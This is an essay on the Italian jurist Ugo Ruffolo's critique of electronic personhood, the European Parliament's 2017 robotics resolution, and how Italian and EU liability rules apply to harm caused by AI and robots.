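# Ugo Ruffolo on electronic personhood and the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution

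## What the 2017 resolution proposed, and who Ugo Ruffolo is

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status that would let a robot or an AI system hold duties, assets or rights in its own name. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts European Union legislation, to study it as one possible way to settle who pays when a machine that learns and acts on its own injures someone. Many lawyers and engineers objected. One of them was Ugo Ruffolo, an Italian civil lawyer who objected more to the Parliament's reason for the idea than to the idea itself.

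Ruffolo was full professor of civil law and communication law at the University of Bologna. According to Bologna Business School's *Ugo Ruffolo* profile, he now teaches a course there on artificial intelligence and law. He also heads a law firm with offices in Rome, Bologna and Milan. In 2017 he edited the volume *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* and wrote its opening essay, on "liability for algorithms". His article *Il problema della "personalità elettronica"* (2020) compares the duties a machine might bear, which he thinks often get too much attention, with the rights or protections it might receive, which he considers far more relevant. He discussed both "duties" and "rights" again in a 2021 lecture. His fullest treatment of the subject is the 2022 essay *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità*, written for a research project of Astrid, an Italian policy foundation. Ruffolo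 argues that making a robot liable in its own name would not necessarily help the people it injures and could leave them worse off than the existing rules do. He thinks personhood becomes a serious question when it concerns rights, and that society would have an ethical duty to recognise an AI with general intelligence, at least in part, as a person.

### The legal terms

A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. When a bakery company signs a lease, the company owes the rent, and the landlord normally cannot collect it from the shareholders. The bakery's oven is a thing, or *res* in the Latin that Ruffolo uses, which the company can buy, sell or scrap. If the oven door burns a customer, the customer sues the company or the manufacturer, because an oven cannot own property or owe damages. The law today also treats a robot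 as a thing.

Under fault liability, the general rule in article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code, a person who causes harm must compensate the victim only if they acted intentionally or negligently. For example, a cyclist who rides into a pedestrian while reading a message must pay. Strict liability does not depend on intention or negligence. If a dog slips its lead and bites a passer-by, its owner is liable under article 2052 even if the owner was careful, unless the owner proves that a chance event caused the bite. The difference matters a great deal for robots because a machine can cause harm even when no one has been careless.

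### What the Parliament asked for

In the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control. It described this autonomy as purely technological, so its argument does not depend on whether a robot is conscious. The argument starts in the recitals, the lettered reasons that precede the requests. In recital AB, the Parliament said that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be regarded as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user, which raises the question of whether the ordinary liability rules are enough. In recital AC, it asked whether the law needs a new category for robots.

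Recitals AD to AF do not fit together well. In recital AD, the Parliament said that a robot cannot be liable under current law, and that existing rules cover harm that can be traced to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. It added that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could also be strictly liable. In recital AE, it confirmed that product liability, the producer's liability for defective products, applies to robots, as do the rules on harmful use. Yet in recital AF, it concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who has to pay.

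That conclusion is too strong. Fault rules may well fail in such a case, but strict liability need not, because the owner of a delivery robot is still its owner whatever the robot decided to do, just as the owner of the dog is. A better reason for concern, given in Recital AI, is that robots that learn from their own experience will behave in ways nobody can fully predict. This weakens any rule that depends on what a person could have foreseen.

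In the numbered paragraphs, the Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. Paragraph 53 left open whether the law should use strict liability or what the Parliament called risk management. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove only the damage and the causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Risk management would focus on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, such as a fleet operator who can take every vehicle off the road overnight, rather than on the person who acted negligently. Paragraph 56 states that liability should be proportional to the instructions a robot has received and to its degree of autonomy, so that longer training increases the trainer's share. It adds that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

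Paragraph 59 lists six possible solutions for the Commission to weigh in its impact assessment, the study of consequences that accompanies a legislative proposal:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would buy much as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay out where insurance is missing;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to such a fund, or who jointly take out insurance;
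- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single contribution and periodic ones;
- (e) a public register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the limits of cover for property damage;
- (f) "in the long run", a new legal status under which the most advanced robots, if no others, could count as electronic persons and would themselves owe compensation for the harm they do.

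Options (a) to (e) do not require a new kind of person. An insurer can pay for the harm a robot does while the robot remains a thing in law, and a registration number can link a robot to a fund as a number plate links a car to a policy. Only option (f) would change a robot's legal status, and its drafters worded it cautiously. The status would come in the long run, the robots "could" receive it, and the law would "possibly" apply it where they decide autonomously or deal with third parties on their own. It would also cover less than the phrase "AI personhood" suggests, because the Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot requires at least a minor physical support, which excludes a program with no body of its own.

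Paragraph 52 applies to all six. Whatever solution the Union chose, the Parliament wanted no restriction on the type or extent of damages merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. This safeguard covers death and injury but not damage to property, an exception relevant to Ruffolo's argument that personhood would reduce what victims recover.

The resolution did not make law. The Parliament can ask the Commission to propose legislation but cannot propose it itself, and the Commission, according to Deccan Chronicle's report *Robots and artificial intelligence*, may refuse if it gives its reasons. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, according to the official minutes, which the Polish edition of the Official Journal carries as *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r.* (2017). Deccan Chronicle reports the same result. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a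 summary in the Parliament's online record of its procedures, the Legislative Observatory, instead gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, which was the result of a separate ballot on the word "strictly" in the phrase "strictly liable" in recital AD.

According to the minutes, an amendment to delete paragraph 59(f), on electronic persons, narrowly failed that day, by 285 votes to 313 with 20 abstentions. Members voted separately to keep the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56, which left some room for holding robots responsible in the future.

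The division was already clear in the previous afternoon's debate, recorded in the Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member in charge of the report, insisted that robots are not human and that nobody meant to treat them as such. Dita Charanzová, speaking for the Internal Market Committee, called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, for the Industry Committee, objected instead that electronic personality and strict liability would both shift responsibility from the individuals who use robots onto robots or manufacturers. Carlos Moedas replied for the Commission that it was already evaluating the product liability directive and would need to consult more widely before it could say whether new legislation was necessary. He did not mention electronic persons in his reply.

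By then the proposal was much weaker than the one Delvaux first put to the Legal Affairs Committee. In her draft report of 31 May 2016, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, she declared the ordinary liability rules insufficient, while the adopted recital AB leaves open whether they are. She called for new rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, and proposed strict liability as the general rule. She also proposed that other parties' responsibility should fall as a robot's capacity to learn or act autonomously grew. Members replaced that principle with the statement that, for now, a human must be held responsible.

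The 2017 resolution changed the substance of Delvaux's clause on electronic persons as well as its tone. It put them off to the long run and gave them only one stated attribute, a duty to pay for damage. Delvaux had proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", of which the duty to compensate was only one, and had not postponed them. Her compensation fund could also have received investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, which comes close to giving the robot money of its own. The resolution also dropped a passing reference to robots that might become self-aware.

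### How the idea lapsed

Opposition outside the Parliament centred on an open letter to the Commission. Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois and sits on the ethics committee of the French research centre CNRS, wrote it in March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that the signatories called the plan to give robots a legal status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

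The signatories gave a technical reason and a legal one, both of which Gizmodo quoted at length. On the technical side, they said the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots, understood unpredictability and self-learning only superficially, and let science fiction influence its view of the field. They therefore rejected the premise that nobody could prove liability for what a self-learning machine does. On the legal side, they argued that no existing model of personhood fits robots. Under the human model, a robot would acquire rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The company model requires human beings to represent and direct the legal person, and the signatories held that a robot has none.

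The technical reason bears directly on the resolution, because recital AF depends on that premise. The human-rights argument applies less well to the adopted text. It would have applied to the 2016 draft, which included "specific rights", but the adopted paragraph mentions only an obligation, and legislators can impose an obligation to pay without granting a right to dignity. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found it circular to say that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He agreed that current robots have no moral standing, but objected to ruling it out for future ones.

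Critics have also tended to read more into paragraph 59(f) than it contains. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), a message on the blog of the trade fair SIDO Lyon, Nevejans described the resolution as proposing that the Union adopt legal personality for robots. Ruffolo calls the passage an *auspicio*, a hope or wish, for direct robot liability. But the Parliament had asked for a study of the option alongside five others. The "naive misunderstanding" of which Ruffolo accuses the Parliament therefore looks more tentative than he allows, though this does not answer his objections, which concern what would follow if the Union adopted the option.

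In November 2019, the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* that liability law did not need to give autonomous systems legal personality. The group reasoned that even the harm done by fully autonomous technology generally results from risks that the law can attribute to human beings or to existing legal persons such as companies. Where it does not, new rules for those existing persons would work better than creating a new kind of person. The group added that an electronic person would need its own funds for a claim against it to be worth anything, and that those funds would in effect cap the compensation. Claimants would then try to get around the cap by pursuing the people behind the machine, as creditors sometimes do with companies.

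In October 2020 the Parliament dropped the idea in a resolution recommending a civil liability regime for artificial intelligence. Ruffolo reports with approval that members were convinced that well-functioning liability rules needed only specific and coordinated adjustments, not a complete revision, and that they expressly found legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. Their reason resembled the expert group's: when an AI system causes harm, someone has nearly always built it, deployed it or interfered with it. They acknowledged that opacity and autonomy can make it very hard to trace a particular harm to a particular human decision. They proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, an approach that recital AF had treated as unavailable three years earlier.

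The Union's later measures did not reopen the question and still treated AI systems as things. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who supply or use AI systems, and the new product liability directive of the same year applies to manufacturers and other businesses. An AI liability proposal, which the Commission made in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier for victims to sue human beings and companies.

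## Why Ruffolo thinks personhood would not help victims

Ruffolo's main objection to electronic personhood as a liability rule is that it could reduce the money victims recover. A robot with legal personality would pay for damage out of its own assets, which he expects to be small in many cases. The people liable today presumably have more money. They include the robot's producer, owner, trainer, and custodian (the person who controls a thing and is liable for the damage it does). The law does not cap what they owe, and a victim can sometimes claim against several of them. If the law released all of them and held liable "the machine and it alone", victims would recover less than they do now, perhaps much less.

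In an invented example, a warehouse robot injures a visitor and causes €1 million of harm. The robot is an electronic person with €200,000 in its account. If the law has released the producer from liability, the visitor gets €200,000 and bears the other €800,000 herself. If the producer is still liable alongside the robot, she can collect the full €1 million. She is then slightly better protected than under today's rules, because she could still collect the robot's €200,000 if the producer went bankrupt.

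Suppose the law releases the producer but requires the robot to carry €1 million of liability insurance. The insurer then pays the whole sum, and the release costs the visitor nothing. The release would hurt her only in a worse accident, such as one causing €1.5 million of harm, where the insurance and the robot's own money would cover €1.2 million and leave her €300,000 short.

The argument therefore works only if the law has released everyone else from liability and the robot has too little money or insurance to cover the harm. Personhood alone causes neither. Ruffolo concedes part of this later in the essay, where he writes that a robot's direct liability would not automatically exclude that of its producer, owner, custodian or user. He makes the point to show how complicated the claims would become, but it also means that victims would lose out only if legislators chose to release these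 other parties.

Producers' ability to pay is also less certain than Ruffolo suggests. A producer with unlimited liability still cannot pay more than it has, and Italian law lets founders set up a limited company with one euro of capital. The operator of a robot fleet could already put each machine in a separate company. The manufacturer would still be liable for defects, though, and Ruffolo wants to keep that protection.

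The 2017 resolution partly answers the objection. Paragraph 52, the safeguard for victims of death and injury, would rule out a statutory cap of €200,000. It may not help a visitor who wins a judgment for €1 million against a robot that has only €200,000, since the robot could not pay the rest. Compulsory insurance, option (a) in paragraph 59, would help her up to the sum insured. The compensation fund in option (b) would also help if it were large enough.

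Option (c), which limits liability for those who contribute to a fund or take out insurance, could leave victims worse off. It is close to the release from liability that Ruffolo fears, and victims could face it even if the robot remained a thing in law. Ruffolo's own remedy for self-driving cars is similar to the Parliament's. He suggests compulsory insurance that pays even when nobody is liable, or a fund financed by certain producers, and he accepts that such payments might not fully compensate victims.

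### Slaves and the peculium

Ruffolo supports his argument by comparing AI systems to Roman slaves, calling them "algorithmic slaves". Roman slaves could think and learn, yet their masters owned them as things. A master could appoint a slave to run a business, or could let him manage a peculium, a fund that could limit the master's liability for the slave's dealings. Suppose a slave with a peculium of 200 coins owed a wine merchant 1,000. The merchant could generally recover no more than 200 if the master had only let the slave trade with the fund, but the master owed the full 1,000 if he had put the slave in charge of the shop. Ruffolo infers that victims do better when somebody else is liable for the slave or the machine than when they can recover only from a fund in its name.

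Lawyers have compared automata with Roman slaves since the 1890s, but some historians of Roman law now object that the comparison uses only the features that fit. Roman jurists treated slaves as property but also classed them among persons. A freed slave might become a citizen, whereas a machine has no comparable status to gain. The law of slavery also changed greatly over the centuries, so there was no single Roman model to borrow. On this view, the analogy is acceptable as a metaphor, but lawyers cannot derive rules from it.

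The comparison fits accidents especially poorly, because the peculium mainly concerned debts from trade. When a slave injured someone or damaged property, the master could usually choose between paying and handing the slave over to the victim, so his liability had a limit too. Under a similar rule for robots, an owner could hand over the robot instead of paying, which would do little for a visitor with €1 million of injuries.

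None of this weakens the limited-assets argument much, because that argument depends on whether the fund can cover victims' losses, not on Roman law. But the peculium does show that a legal system can cap liability at a fund without treating whoever manages it as a full legal person, and several modern writers have proposed a digital version. Ruffolo accepts that something can be liable and hold assets without legal personality, so his objection is really to any arrangement that limits claims to an inadequate fund, whether or not the robot is a person.

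### The rules he would use instead

Ruffolo would rely on rules that Italy already has. He argues that codes descended from Roman law and the French Civil Code of 1804 dealt with slaves, employees and animals long before intelligent machines existed, and that unnecessary new rules can disturb the rest of the system in unforeseen ways. His best evidence is that French judges developed the 1804 code's passing mention of liability for things in one's custody into a general rule that covered cars and industrial machinery. His account of Italy supports him less, because the legislature there thought it necessary to write new articles on dangerous activities and vehicles in the Civil Code of 1942.

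Under article 2050, whoever carries out a dangerous activity must pay for the damage it causes unless they prove they took all suitable measures to avoid it. Ruffolo thinks AI can make an activity dangerous even if it makes that activity safer on average. Self-driving cars may prevent most accidents and still be more dangerous to pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. Italian courts have traditionally not counted car manufacture or medical treatment as dangerous, but he points out that they changed their view of blood transfusions after the arrival of HIV. He also expected the "high-risk" label in the AI Act, then only a proposal, to serve as official recognition of danger. In the final Act the label triggers regulatory duties, and Italian judges still have to decide whether it matters under article 2050.

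Under article 2051, a custodian pays for damage done by a thing in their control unless they prove that a chance event caused it. Ruffolo would apply this to whoever runs an AI system and, where possible, to its trainer. But if a robot learns a harmful habit that nobody could have predicted, its custodian will say that the habit was a chance event. Ruffolo hopes that classifying AI activities as dangerous would help to clarify what counts as chance, but he does not resolve the question. If a court accepted the custodian's defence, the victim would be left without this remedy in the cases that worried the Parliament.

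Under article 2054, the driver of a vehicle must pay for damage unless they prove that they did everything possible to avoid it. The owner is also liable, unless the car was on the road against their will. Both are liable for defects in construction and maintenance too, under the article's fourth paragraph (Ruffolo cites the second). Ruffolo argues that even a car without a steering wheel legally has a driver, the human in command, because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires one. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 weakens this argument by allowing an approved automated driving system to satisfy the requirement.

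Ruffolo's most original proposal is to treat a learning algorithm, under product liability law, as a component of the product and its author as a component producer, liable directly to the people the product injures. He argues that the algorithm determines both what the product is when it leaves the factory and what it later becomes. The algorithm would be defective if it lacked built-in limits to stop the machine from learning harmful or unlawful behaviour. He asks only that the machine keep within the law, and leaves harder moral choices out of the test.

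Ruffolo rejects applying article 2052, on animals, to AI by analogy, an idea in which a group of experts advising the Italian government saw some appeal in 2019. He argues that an animal's intelligence is limited but general, since it knows that fire burns and that objects fall, while artificial intelligence is narrow. That contrast is less sharp now than it was in 2022, because one model can now handle tasks in many fields. His other reason has held up better. The code has one article for animals and another for things, and a robot is a thing. The choice makes little difference, because a custodian under article 2051 and an animal's owner under article 2052 have the same defence of chance.

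Article 2049 matters more. It makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongful act even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. Ruffolo says the article presupposes a wrong committed with human awareness and will, which a machine cannot commit. This seems inconsistent with his Roman comparison, because he praises the master's liability for the slave but declines to use the modern rule that most resembles it. He would answer that liability based on custody and ownership achieves much the same result, but a custodian can plead chance as a defence, which an employer cannot do.

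One example of how the rules divide liability is a self-driving car that continues to learn on the road and hits a pedestrian away from a marked crossing.

| Rule | Who would pay the pedestrian | How they could avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2054 | The driver and the owner | The driver proves that everything possible was done, or the owner that the car was used against their will; neither defence works for a construction or maintenance defect |
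| Article 2051 | The custodian, such as a taxi company running the car | By proving a chance event |
| Article 2050 | The manufacturer, if a court treats making such cars as dangerous | By proving that it took all suitable measures |
| Product liability | The manufacturer and, for Ruffolo, the author of the learning algorithm | For example, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
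| Article 2043 | A careless trainer or user | The pedestrian has to prove intention or negligence |

The pedestrian could often bring more than one of these claims, though she could not be compensated twice for the same loss. The owner's compulsory motor insurance would normally pay her first, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the car alone were liable, she could claim only against its assets and insurance.

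### The dispute over article 2050

The main gap in product liability for machines that learn is development risk, the risk of a defect that could not have been discovered with the knowledge of the time. A producer who proves that the defect was undiscoverable does not have to pay. Ruffolo tries to close this gap with article 2050. He argues that making a product unusually likely to contain undiscoverable defects is a dangerous activity, so the victim can also sue on that basis.

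His opponents reply that European law does not allow this. Since 2002 the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated product liability as a uniform regime, which member states may not make more generous to victims. Ruffolo answers that the Court was dealing with rules on defective products and left the general grounds of liability in national law unchanged. In a judgment of June 2021 the Court again accepted claims based on other grounds, "such as" fault or a warranty against hidden defects, which he reads as examples, not a full list. He adds that the Italian Court of Cassation, in a 2009 case about harm from smoking, helped establish that victims can claim under both sets of rules.

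He also points out that his opponents' view would, oddly, give consumers less protection than businesses. If a defective machine destroyed a family's car, the family could claim only under product liability rules. Those rules do not cover an identical car that a firm uses for business, so the firm could use article 2050.

This is a good argument for letting victims use article 2050 in general. It is weaker for development risk, because a claim that hidden defects make an activity dangerous is hard to distinguish from a claim about a defect. Ruffolo also accepts that, under article 2050, courts must judge the producer's precautions by the knowledge available when it made or sold the product. If nobody could have found the fault in the car's learning, a manufacturer that had taken every suitable precaution known at the time would escape liability under article 2050 too, and the victim would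 bear the loss. The manufacturer would have to pay if it had left out a suitable precaution, on Ruffolo's reading even if that precaution would not have prevented the accident.

The gap matters less for cars, because article 2054 makes the driver and owner liable for construction defects even when the producer has a defence. It matters more for a surgical robot or a delivery robot that the article does not cover.

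### What later legislation adopted

Ruffolo claims that interpreting existing rules is mostly enough, with possible additions to product liability. Strazzera (2026), in *Automazione ed autonomia nell'attività giuridica*, starts from a similar premise, that the legal system always contains an answer to a new case, though lawyers may have to stretch an old rule or apply it by analogy. On that premise, a court will reach some result, but the victim may have to go through several appeals to learn what it is.

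The European Union chose to legislate on product liability. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for Italy and the other member states to transpose it. Under the directive, software is a product and a component can be intangible, so a company that supplies defective learning software for a car can be liable to an injured pedestrian alongside the carmaker. This is most of what Ruffolo wanted for the author of an algorithm. However, information as such, including mere source code, is not a product, so a researcher who only publishes a mathematical method would not be liable as a manufacturer.

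The directive comes even closer to his idea of built-in limits. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, the public can expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that results. Ruffolo had reached much the same position by interpreting the old rules. He acknowledged that reading them to treat software as a component was contested, but the new directive removes that doubt.

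It also lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Interpretation alone could hardly have produced these rules. Ruffolo mentions the opacity of AI systems but gives much less attention to proof than to the choice of defendant. Proof may be the bigger obstacle for the pedestrian, who cannot inspect the car's software.

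The legislators did not follow Ruffolo on development risk. They kept the defence, though a manufacturer that still controls a product through updates must now keep up with new knowledge for as long as that control lasts. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify it in the public interest, and Italy could do this when it transposes the directive. The directive also preserves national claims on grounds other than defectiveness, so Ruffolo could still invoke article 2050. His opponents can reply that a specific and limited power to remove the defence would be pointless if a general rule of national law already had the same effect.

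For claims based on fault, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs these claims, much as Ruffolo recommended, though the Commission's reason was unrelated to his arguments.

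Italy's AI statute, Law 132/2025, left articles 2049 to 2054 unchanged and did not make AI systems legal persons. But parliament gave the government twelve months to adopt decrees on AI and instructed it to use them to protect people who bring civil liability claims, including through specific rules on the burden of proof.

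## Machine fault, and personhood as protection

Ruffolo thinks that in 2017 the Parliament overlooked a problem that would arise even if a robot had plenty of money. If a robot became a person and had to pay damages under article 2043 on the same terms as everyone else, a court would first have to decide whether it had acted intentionally or negligently, and it is not obvious that a machine can. Ruffolo sees two possible solutions and thinks both would cause problems.

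Suppose a human surgeon and a surgical robot each cut the same nerve during the same kind of operation. Neither made a mistake that a careful surgeon would have avoided, and neither patient had agreed to run that risk. Each patient suffers €100,000 of harm. The surgeon works for a hospital and has no contract of her own with her patient, so her personal liability depends on article 2043. She was not negligent and owes nothing. (The hospital's own liability is a separate matter.)

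The law could make the robot pay because the injury was unlawful, without looking for fault. The robot's patient would then receive €100,000, while the surgeon would owe her own patient nothing for an identical injury. Alternatively, lawyers could define intention and negligence for machines, and the robot would pay only when its conduct met either definition. Ruffolo thinks the law would still treat the two patients unequally, because robotic fault would not match human fault.

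The second solution can treat both patients equally. If a court judged the robot by the standard it applies to the surgeon, neither patient would receive anything. The court would not have to examine the robot's mind. Ruffolo himself notes that fault has become steadily more "objective", meaning that judges compare conduct with a standard and pay less attention to what the person was thinking. The inequality would return only if judges expected more of robots than of people, perhaps because a robot's hand does not shake. Ruffolo's remaining worry is that fault without any state of mind would distort article 2043, the code's model of liability for blameworthy conduct.

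The inequality in the first solution is also ordinary. A careful dog owner must pay for a bite, while a careful jogger who knocks someone over owes nothing. Ruffolo's preferred rules would have a similar effect in the operating theatre. The hospital, as the robot's custodian, would have to compensate a patient injured by the robot unless it proved that a chance event caused the injury, while a patient suing the surgeon would have to prove negligence. Unequal treatment is therefore a weak reason to reject personhood in particular.

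Ruffolo allows that a legislature could also write a special rule for robots, but he objects that this would raise more questions than it settled. Legislators would have to decide, for example, whether the rule also covered broken contracts, and whether a robot could itself be liable as the custodian of another machine. But Italian legislators solved comparable drafting problems for dangerous activities and vehicles in the 1942 code. Paragraph 59(f) of the resolution also describes electronic persons as making good "any damage they may cause" and does not mention fault, so it fits strict liability at least as well as article 2043. Ruffolo's dilemma is a good objection to making robots persons and leaving article 2043 as it is, but a much weaker objection to a statute that states when a robot must pay.

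Even a well-drafted statute would not answer an objection based on deterrence. Fanetti (2022), in *Intelligenza artificiale, personalità e responsabilità extracontrattuale*, reports the argument that a machine cannot be responsible because it did not choose how to act and has no will that a threatened penalty could influence. Paying damages gives a surgeon a reason to operate differently next time, but it would not give a robot one. Liability would improve the robot's conduct only if the cost reached someone who could change its design, such as a manufacturer paying higher insurance premiums.

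### The comparison with companies

Ruffolo draws on company law, because courts already find companies at fault although companies have no minds. Under Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, a company can be liable for crimes committed in its interest, even if nobody has identified the individual offender. The penalties include fines, confiscation and bans on doing business. Ruffolo stresses that a company's negligence or bad faith is not entirely the same as that of the people who run it. For example, one manager may know that a valve sticks, and another may know that the plant is about to run at full pressure. Neither knows enough to foresee an explosion, but a court might still blame the company for failing to connect the two facts.

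But companies have people behind them, as the signatories of the 2018 open letter pointed out. Fanetti quotes the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who wrote in the same year that companies can meaningfully have intentions and can be praised or punished because real people set them up and run them. Delaware law, for example, requires every member of a corporation's board to be a human being.

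The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern thinks a founder could get around the requirement by setting up a limited liability company, which is more flexible than a corporation, signing an agreement that leaves its decisions to an AI system, and then withdrawing, so that the company continues without members. Fanetti is not convinced that this is a route to electronic personhood, because the legal person would be the company, not the software that manages it. A human manager does not become liable for a company's debts by running it, and presumably an AI manager would not either.

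Ruffolo accepts that the human element is the important difference and that the comparison answers only part of the question. Because machines have no human state of mind to examine, he expects the law to judge them by their outward conduct even more than it does companies. He also reports that some authors, mostly writing in English, find something like a state of mind in the machine itself by distinguishing consciousness, meaning a sense of oneself, from awareness of one's conduct. On this view, a chess program is aware of its move, and a surgical robot of its incision, because each represents the goal that its action serves. The robot's conduct could then count as deliberate under article 2043 even if the robot had no sense of itself.

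The distinction helps with intention more than with negligence. The robot that cut the nerve was not trying to cut it, and people are often negligent because they are unaware of a danger they should have noticed. A court would still need a standard of care to find a robot negligent, and the distinction does not provide one.

### Protection before liability

Ruffolo explains why he puts protection first in passages that Fanetti quotes from Ruffolo's 2020 article. Society would come to see the machine as having some dignity as a "being", and the law would make it a person to protect it. Once it was a person, the law could also hold it directly liable, "but not vice versa". Since he thinks liability doesn't require personhood, the main use of personhood is to confer rights.

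In the 2022 essay, Ruffolo ties the ethical duty of recognition to general intelligence and doubts that self-awareness should be the only test. He thinks it unscientific to assume that a non-human intelligence must always be inferior as well as different, and he suspects that a machine that knows is easier to build than one that feels. He therefore suggests that protection could depend at least partly on a machine's ability to make decisions and communicate with people, whatever happens inside it. He draws this idea from the work of the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner on software agents.

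He would again expect such a machine to be "moral" only in the sense of obeying the law, which it would not need to understand as a human does. He compares it to translation software that picks statistically likely words without understanding what they mean.

Other Italian writers disagree about the test. Like Ruffolo, De Bona (2022), in *Verso la tutela giuridica dei sistemi intelligenti*, favours the capacity to decide and communicate over self-consciousness. In De Bona's view, however, lawyers must decide what recognition and protection to give intelligent systems before they can settle who is liable for the damage, whereas Ruffolo thinks courts can deal with liability now, under the existing rules. Taddei Elmi, in *Il Quid, il Quomodo e il Quid iuris dell'IA*, accepts that a legislature could give AI legal personality, but argues that AI would go beyond the division between things and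 persons only if future technology made it conscious.

Taddei Elmi's test has the advantage that it is easier to see why a conscious being would need protection. Ruffolo's main modern comparison is with animals, which remain property but are now treated by the law as sentient beings rather than mere things. He finds an earlier example in Roman slavery. A person with the right to use someone else's flock and keep what it produced owned the newborn lambs. But a slave woman's child belonged to her owner, not to the person entitled to use her, because the jurists would not class a human child as produce. In both cases the law came to treat some property differently from the rest.

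Animals and slaves can suffer, though, and that is a large part of the reason for protecting them. Ruffolo describes intelligent machines as neither sentient nor emotional, at least not in the human way. Someone could argue that a machine able to decide has goals, and that frustrating those goals wrongs it, but he does not develop this argument. Legal personality does not always require a mind. Fanetti mentions New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person under a 2017 statute. A legislature could likewise protect machines for reasons unrelated to their intelligence, but Ruffolo argues that intelligence itself can deserve recognition.

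The animal comparison also suggests that protection may not require personhood. The law can forbid cruelty to a dog even though the dog is its owner's property. Ruffolo leaves room for this, since he often writes of rights "or at least" protections and says that a robot would remain property, as the slave did, even if the law treated it as a person to some degree. The ethical duty he describes might therefore lead only to a statute barring owners from destroying intelligent machines on a whim.

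Ruffolo suggests that recognition may be only a matter of time, but he gives two accounts of what would bring it about. In one, general intelligence makes recognition a moral requirement. In the other, recognition follows once public feeling has matured enough that people want it. The two accounts could lead to different results, because people may grow fond of a simple companion robot and remain indifferent to a far more capable program that runs a warehouse. Ruffolo does not say whether intelligence or public feeling should decide.

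### Orders to stop, correct or delete

Ruffolo expects the law to treat an electronic person more strictly than a human being, making it strictly liable for nearly everything it did wrong, possibly even under article 2043. He criticised the Parliament for very similar unequal treatment, but defends it here on the ground that the machine is not human. He would extend this approach to criminal and administrative penalties. A machine could still be punished only for something the law had already made an offence, but the requirement of guilt would weaken and might disappear.

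Ruffolo also thinks that orders against the machine may often be more useful than compensation. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to save time by pushing through crowds. A court could order it off the pavement or have its software altered or, if nothing else worked, deleted. The severity of the order would depend on how far the robot had departed from acceptable behaviour and how dangerous it was to people, not on how much it was to blame. He bases this on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before harm occurs.

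He would like courts to have such powers now, while the law still treats robots as things. The orders would bind the robot's owner and anyone else liable for what it does. This may be the most practical proposal in this part of his essay, since it would protect pedestrians from the robot and does not depend on any view about personhood.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with the dignity of a person. The law sometimes restricts people who are dangerous but blameless, for instance by quarantining someone with an infectious disease, but it does not kill them. Ruffolo's scheme looks more like the law on dogs, which protects them from cruelty by their owners but lets the authorities have dangerous ones put down. Elsewhere he has suggested that the criminal law should protect intelligent machines from abuse by their owners, including attempts to discipline them privately. That protection is compatible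 with deletion if it is mainly against the owner and a court must find a real danger before ordering the deletion, but not if personhood includes anything like a right to life. Ruffolo asks which minimum "human rights" should extend to intelligent machines but does not answer.

His phrase "human-centred but not anthropocentric", in the heading of the essay's last section, seems to describe this compromise. A machine would not have to resemble a human being to deserve recognition, but human safety would come first in any conflict. His wording is inconsistent, because the section ends by calling for precaution guided by "anthropocentric primacy". Most likely, he uses "anthropocentric" in two senses, rejecting it as a test of which beings deserve protection but accepting it as a rule about whose safety has priority.

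### Whether present systems meet his test

In 2022, Ruffolo could treat general intelligence as a matter for the future. Cerea's *Responsabilità civile e sistemi "intelligenti"*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, likewise described machine learning as more automatic than autonomous, because a machine that learns becomes more accurate at a specific task within limits that a person has set. By late 2026, a single AI model can hold a conversation, write software, prove mathematical theorems that had long been open, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such systems decide and communicate in the everyday sense of those words, but it is unclear whether they meet Ruffolo's test, because he never says how general an intelligence must be. He asks how intelligent, and in what way, a machine would have to be to deserve protection, but leaves the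 question open.

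## How other civil-law scholars answer the question

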